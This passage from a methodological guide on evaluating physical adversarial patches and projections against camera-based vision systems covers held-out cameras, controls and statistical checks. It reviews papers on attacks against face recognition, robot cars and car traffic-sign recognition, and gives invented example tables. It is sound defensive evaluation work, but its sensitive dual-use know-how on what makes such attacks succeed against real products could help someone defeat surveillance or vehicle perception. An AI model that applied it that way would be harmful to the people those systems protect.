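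A tester should also stop the optimisation before measuring its success. In the outdoor trial, the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. However, these scores come from the last round of learning, and the scores fluctuated from round to round, so a tester who picks a good round can mistake chance for success. Fixing the pattern and then taking 20 new photographs avoids this.

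The method is impractical for printed patches because the attacker might have to print a thousand versions. An attacker can optimise a pattern on a screen and print only the final one, but the optimisation then doesn't account for what is lost in printing.

### Checks against fitting the proxy

An attack made through a proxy or a particular camera may exploit details that other cameras don't share. The main safeguard is to hold out whole cameras for testing, using none of their photographs to train the proxy, choose its settings or decide when to stop. Holding out some photographs from a camera already in use is not enough, because they come from the same lens, sensor and processing as the others. The held-out cameras should also have ISPs from different makers.

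Invented success rates show how to read the result:

| Patch | Cameras used in the design | Held-out cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Made without a camera model | 55% | 45% |
| Made with a proxy | 90% | 60% |

The proxy appears to add 35 percentage points on the cameras used in the design but only 15 on the held-out cameras. The 15-point gain is the one to report for unknown cameras. The row without a camera model is necessary because the held-out cameras may be harder to fool even without the proxy, as they are here by 10 points.

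If the designer looks at the held-out results and then improves the patch, those cameras are no longer held out. With only a few cameras, the designer can leave out one at a time. For six cameras, the designer makes six patches, each made with five cameras and tested on the one left out.

It is unclear how many cameras a design needs to be optimised for. In *VIPA*, Han and colleagues tested a similar question for viewpoints. A projection optimised for one viewpoint caused a wrong label in 51% of cases from new viewpoints, compared with 69% for five viewpoints and 79% for nine. They used one camera throughout, and the same experiment would be worth doing with the number of cameras varied instead.

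Another check is to compare the proxy's output with real photographs of the patch. The tester prints the patch, photographs it with locked camera settings, and aligns the photograph with the proxy's prediction. The two should differ only slightly more than repeated frames differ from each other. Testing on ordinary photographs is a poor substitute, because a proxy can reproduce them well and still be wrong about an adversarial pattern, as the work on local proxies found.

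The tester should also compare the detector's internal scores on the predicted and real images, because images with similar pixels can still produce different scores. If the detector's confidence is 0.1 on the proxy's predicted images and 0.6 on the real photographs, the proxy is missing something that affects the detector.

Printing the patch at several stages of the optimisation, perhaps after 10, 30, 60 and 100 rounds, tests whether patches that score better on the proxy also work better in real tests. The proxy scores will normally improve from stage to stage. If the real results improve too, the proxy is useful even if its exact scores are wrong. If the real results stop improving after 30 rounds, the later rounds have only fitted the patch to the proxy, and the version from round 30 is the one to test on the held-out cameras.

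## Judging a published result by its camera details

Five questions about the camera are a starting point for a reviewer deciding whether a paper's claim is wider than its test, and for an engineer deciding whether a product falls within the tested conditions. A paper that leaves one unanswered is seldom worthless, but it usually supports only a narrower conclusion.

| Question | Conclusion that falls without an answer | Conclusion that survives |
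|---|---|---|
| Which camera helped to make the attack, and which tested it? | The attack works on cameras the attacker has never used. | It worked on the camera that took the test photographs. |
| Which settings did the camera choose for itself? | The pattern caused the errors, rather than a change in exposure, colour or focus. | The pattern and the camera's reaction together caused errors. |
| What file reached the model, and how did software resize it? | Anything about distance, patch size or fine detail, and comparisons with other papers. | Comparisons within the paper, if every image took the same route. |
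| Which controls did the testers photograph? | The adversarial design caused the errors. | The model made errors on these photographs. |
| Did the camera and the model change together? | Any explanation of why two results differ. | Each result on its own. |

It is easy to overlook how a test cropped and resized its pictures. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that other researchers' altered stop signs, which had fooled a classifier, did not fool two standard detectors. The classifier had received a crop of the sign, resized to fit its input, while a detector has to find the sign in the whole picture. An engineer whose product doesn't crop pictures in the same way should not assume that a published success rate applies to it.

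The fourth question matters less when the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Unless the chosen label resembles the right one, a classifier with 1,000 labels will rarely produce it by accident. If the classifier produces it often, that is good evidence that the design works, even without a control patch.

Commercial products often fail the fifth question, because the camera, its processing and the model come as one sealed unit. A tester can still report whether the product was fooled, but not which part was responsible.

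### Four recent papers

Four recent papers illustrate the questions. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, photographed printed images. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked face recognition with a pattern on a phone screen. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested small robot cars. Yuan and Zhang, in *AdvScene*, reconstructed real scenes from photographs and rendered patches in them.

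| | Wang, Chou and colleagues | Leonenkova and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Yuan and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test camera | iPhone 14 | One unnamed commercial camera | Unnamed camera on a Yahboom X3 robot | Unnamed |
| Automatic settings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| File and resizing | Resized to 224 × 224; format and cropping not stated | Hidden inside the product | Stated, except for the file format | Not stated |
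| Controls | Unaltered prints | Black, white and random screens, without numbers | Runs without an attack; no plain projection reported | Clean scenes; no plain or random patch |
| Camera and model changed together? | No | Yes | Yes, between the two robots | No, in the physical test |

Wang, Chou and colleagues altered images by adding features of another class. They printed 100 of the altered images at 10 by 10 cm, photographed each print from 10 cm away, and ran the photographs through 12 classifiers. On ResNet-50, one of the three models used to make the attack, 87% of the photographs received the chosen label, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. These are targeted success rates, not the usual ASR. With 100 prints, a gap that large is not due to chance. They used the same phone for every method, so the ranking holds for that phone.

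They also photographed unaltered prints, a control that many researchers omit. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on these photos, so printing and photography caused many errors without any attack. Those errors would have inflated the attack's success rate if every wrong label counted as a success, but they barely affect a count of only the labels the attacker chose.

The main paper doesn't say whether the researchers cropped the photographs. At 10 cm, a camera with a 70-degree view captures an area of about 14 by 10.5 cm. If software squeezed that whole frame into a square of 224 pixels, the square print would be about 160 pixels wide and 213 high, and this distortion could explain some of the lost accuracy. The results suggest that the attack is robust to distance on this phone, since the average rate on the three known models fell only from 83% at 10 cm to 74% at 20 cm, but they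 provide no evidence about other cameras.

In the test by Leonenkova and colleagues, volunteers held a phone near their mouths to stop a commercial camera from recognising them. The two versions of the attack succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, and three earlier methods succeeded in 24% to 28%. A trial counted as a success whenever the camera failed to report the authorised user, and the paper gives no failure rate for the same people without a phone.

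The researchers also tested two online face-recognition models, but they scored those models by similarity between images and the camera by success rate. Because the camera, the model and the measure all differed, the results cannot show whether the camera made the attack stronger or weaker.

The sample may also be smaller than it looks. With five people, five patches per person and five trials per patch, each method had 125 trials, yet all five published rates are multiples of 1/25. This suggests that the researchers counted patches instead of trials, or that the five trials of each patch always gave the same result. Either way, the best new version succeeded with 14 of 25 patches and the best earlier method with 7, which gives $p \approx 0.08$ in Fisher's exact test.

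According to a caption, the camera still detects the person correctly when the screen is black, white or random. Those are the right controls, but the caption gives no counts. "Detects" is also ambiguous, because the attack is meant to leave the face detectable and prevent only recognition. The researchers say that showing the pattern on a screen removes the need for a penalty on abrupt colour changes, but the version with the penalty did slightly better on all three systems.

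If the caption is right, the paper shows that a phone screen can defeat one commercial product. The researchers informed its manufacturer, which is good practice, but they don't name the product, so a customer cannot tell whether their building uses it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five types of attack, but four of them enter the robot's software after the camera has taken the picture, so those four results don't show how well printed patterns would work. The fifth attack uses a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track. It raised the average steering deviation from 0.02 in normal driving to 0.27. Ten runs with the reported spread should give a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.36, wider than the published 0.23 to 0.32, but even 0.18 is far above normal.

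The experiment has better controls than most. Each run began with five seconds of normal driving, ten further runs had no attack, and the researchers kept the lighting within 5%. They also describe the resizing exactly, which anyone repeating the test needs to know. The software takes the lower half of a 640 by 480 frame and squeezes it into a square of 224 pixels, reducing widths to 35% but heights only to 93%. This makes lines running away from the camera much thinner.

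The paper reports no result for plain light of the same brightness. The projector came on in the middle of each run, so the camera may have changed its exposure at the same moment. The projection clearly disturbed the steering, probably because the model mistook the lines for lanes, but glare or a change in exposure could have contributed. The researchers also attribute differences in noise to the two robots' different cameras, but they give no figures. The robots also have different processors and wheels, so comparing their driving would not isolate the effect of the camera.

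The main question for *AdvScene* is how its reconstructed scenes represent the camera. The background comes from real photographs and keeps their exposure, colours and processing, but the patch comes straight from the digital design, without being printed or photographed. Rendering changes the viewpoint, zoom and image position, but not the exposure, focus or image processing. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that they leave out "sensor-specific processing".

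They checked the renderings against photographs of printed patches in seven scenes. The overall success rates were 45.96% and 45.26%, which they report as 99.30% consistency. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For nearly frontal views beyond 3 metres, the success rate was 42% in renderings and 25% in photographs. They disclose this and rely mainly on closer views afterwards. When they report hiding attacks and attacks that aim for any wrong label, they also subtract the failures that occur without a patch, which more researchers should do.

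They found that patches made with random changes of geometry worked over a wide range of views, while patches made only with blur, noise and compression, or only with lower resolution and coarser brightness levels, almost never worked. But the test scenes varied mostly in geometry, so the tests could not show whether simulating a camera's processing helps a patch survive a real camera.

### When an attack fails

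The same questions apply to a failed attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four popular car models. The attacks used stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a speed-limit sign from the car. They tried 30 combinations of attack, car, sign and the academic model used to make the stickers, and ran each combination three times. The cars recognised unaltered signs in every run. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car.

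The original researchers had not released their code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and tested them on academic models first. Two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, and the third did better (85% compared with 61%). Poor copies therefore probably did not cause the failures.

An earlier paper on one of the three attacks reported a success on a commercial car that it did not identify. The failures on four other cars show that this attack doesn't work on commercial cars in general, but the original result could still be correct because the unidentified car may have had a different camera and model. A failure on the same car, with the same software and sign and in similar light, would count against the original result.

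Three failures are also weak evidence about any one combination. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 3 runs extends up to 56%, so an attack that works half the time could have produced that result. This interval can be calculated even when all three runs agree, although the paper argues that statistical significance can't be. The evidence for a low overall success rate is much stronger because it comes from 90 runs.

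The attacks may have failed for reasons other than the cameras, because the model and the rest of the software differed too. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory is a major factor. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared, so an attacker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the car without it resisted all six versions of the stop-sign attack, while the car that two attacks fooled does have it. The test cannot show how much of the remaining difference comes from the cameras.

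Broad conclusions from failed attacks can also become outdated, because the failures apply only to the attacks that existed at the time. In 2017, Lu and colleagues concluded from their failed attacks that "we might not need to worry" in many real circumstances, specifically with autonomous vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) agreed that earlier patterns were insufficient against detectors, but introduced stickers that made a detector report stop signs that weren't there.

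### When one camera is enough

One objection to this scrutiny is that an attacker needs only one success on one camera in use. A demonstration on that camera proves a risk, whatever would have happened on others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. The two successes on the car with the vulnerable stop-sign recognition are a more recent example, and that car's owner faces a risk even though three other cars resisted the attacks.

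A test with one camera is enough if the tester attacked the actual product, with its own camera, automatic settings and model, and used only the access that a real attacker could get. The test still needs controls, because if the product also fails on a plain sticker, the failure isn't specific to the adversarial pattern. The tester does not have to explain which component failed or show that the attack works on other products.

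One success is enough only if the attacker can choose when to stop. Someone trying to get through a door with a palm scanner, for example, may have many attempts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of risk in *CAAP*, using printed patches on the palms of ten people. They counted an attack on a person as successful if the model misidentified at least one of 20 photographs, apparently taken with an ordinary smartphone.

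That is a reasonable measure for an attacker with 20 attempts, but the control should also allow 20 attempts. If a model misidentified 5% of ordinary photographs, and the errors were independent, it would misidentify 64% of people at least once in 20 photographs ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). With an error rate of 1%, the figure would still be 18%. The models in *CAAP* were nearly perfect on ordinary images, so the true figure may be low, but the paper doesn't report this control for the physical test.

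By contrast, an attack that hides a stop sign from a car that remembers the signs it has recognized fails if the car recognizes the sign even once. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that one attack on an academic model hid the sign in 57% of frames, averaged over distance, but they estimated that it would keep the sign hidden for the whole approach only 7% of the time. A single frame in which the sign disappears is therefore very weak evidence that an attack would work on such a car.

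The reply also fails when a laboratory combines its own camera with a public model that no product uses. This shows that an attack is possible, which may be worth publishing, but an engineer still has to test the product. One success also doesn't show how common a weakness is. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* argues that isolated successes hide the limits of patches. This is a fair criticism of a paper that ranks attacks or estimates their danger on the road, but not of a warning to one manufacturer.

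Even a valid warning can be hard to use if it does not name the vulnerable product. Wang, Xie and colleagues list five car models and say they tested four of them, but they do not name the vulnerable one because of an agreement with the manufacturers. This protects its drivers for now, but anyone responsible for a fleet of the listed cars has to repeat the test to find out whether theirs are vulnerable.

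### A reporting table

The entries below describe an invented test. A building's owner wants to know whether a printed patch can hide a person from the detector that processes the lobby camera's images. The tester also used a phone camera to see whether the result extends beyond the lobby camera.

| Item | Lobby camera | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and software | One surveillance camera, firmware 2.1.4 | One phone, system version 18.2 |
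| Camera used to make the patch | None; random changes of size, angle and brightness | Same patch |
| Print and distance | 40 cm square, matt paper, 6 m away | Same print and distance |
| Horizontal field of view, measured | 85° | 70° |
| Patch width at the model's input | 23 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Light | 300 lux, flicker-free lamps | Same |
| Focus | Fixed; checked with a chart | Locked on a chart at 6 m |
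| Exposure and white balance | Automatic in the main run, locked in a second run | Same |
| File | H.264 video at 4 Mbit/s, one frame per clip | JPEG at the phone's default quality |
| Resizing | 1,920 × 1,080 to 640 × 360, area averaging | 4,032 × 3,024 to 640 × 480, area averaging |
| Model and threshold | One detector, weights archived, threshold 0.25 | Same |
| Rule for a miss | No box above the threshold covers half the person | Same |
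| Scenes | 100, over ten sessions, conditions in random order | Same scenes |
| Correct without a patch | 96 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Of these, wrong when photographed again | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong with a plain patch | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong with a random patch | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong with the adversarial patch (ASR) | 61 of 96 (64%) | 22 of 98 (22%) |
| ASR with locked settings | 66 of 95 (69%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Discarded data | One session, repeated after a lamp failed | Same session |
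| Claim supported | The patch often hides a person from this camera in this lobby. | The patch sometimes works on this phone too. |
| Claim not supported | The patch works on surveillance cameras in general. | The phone's image processing explains its lower rate. |
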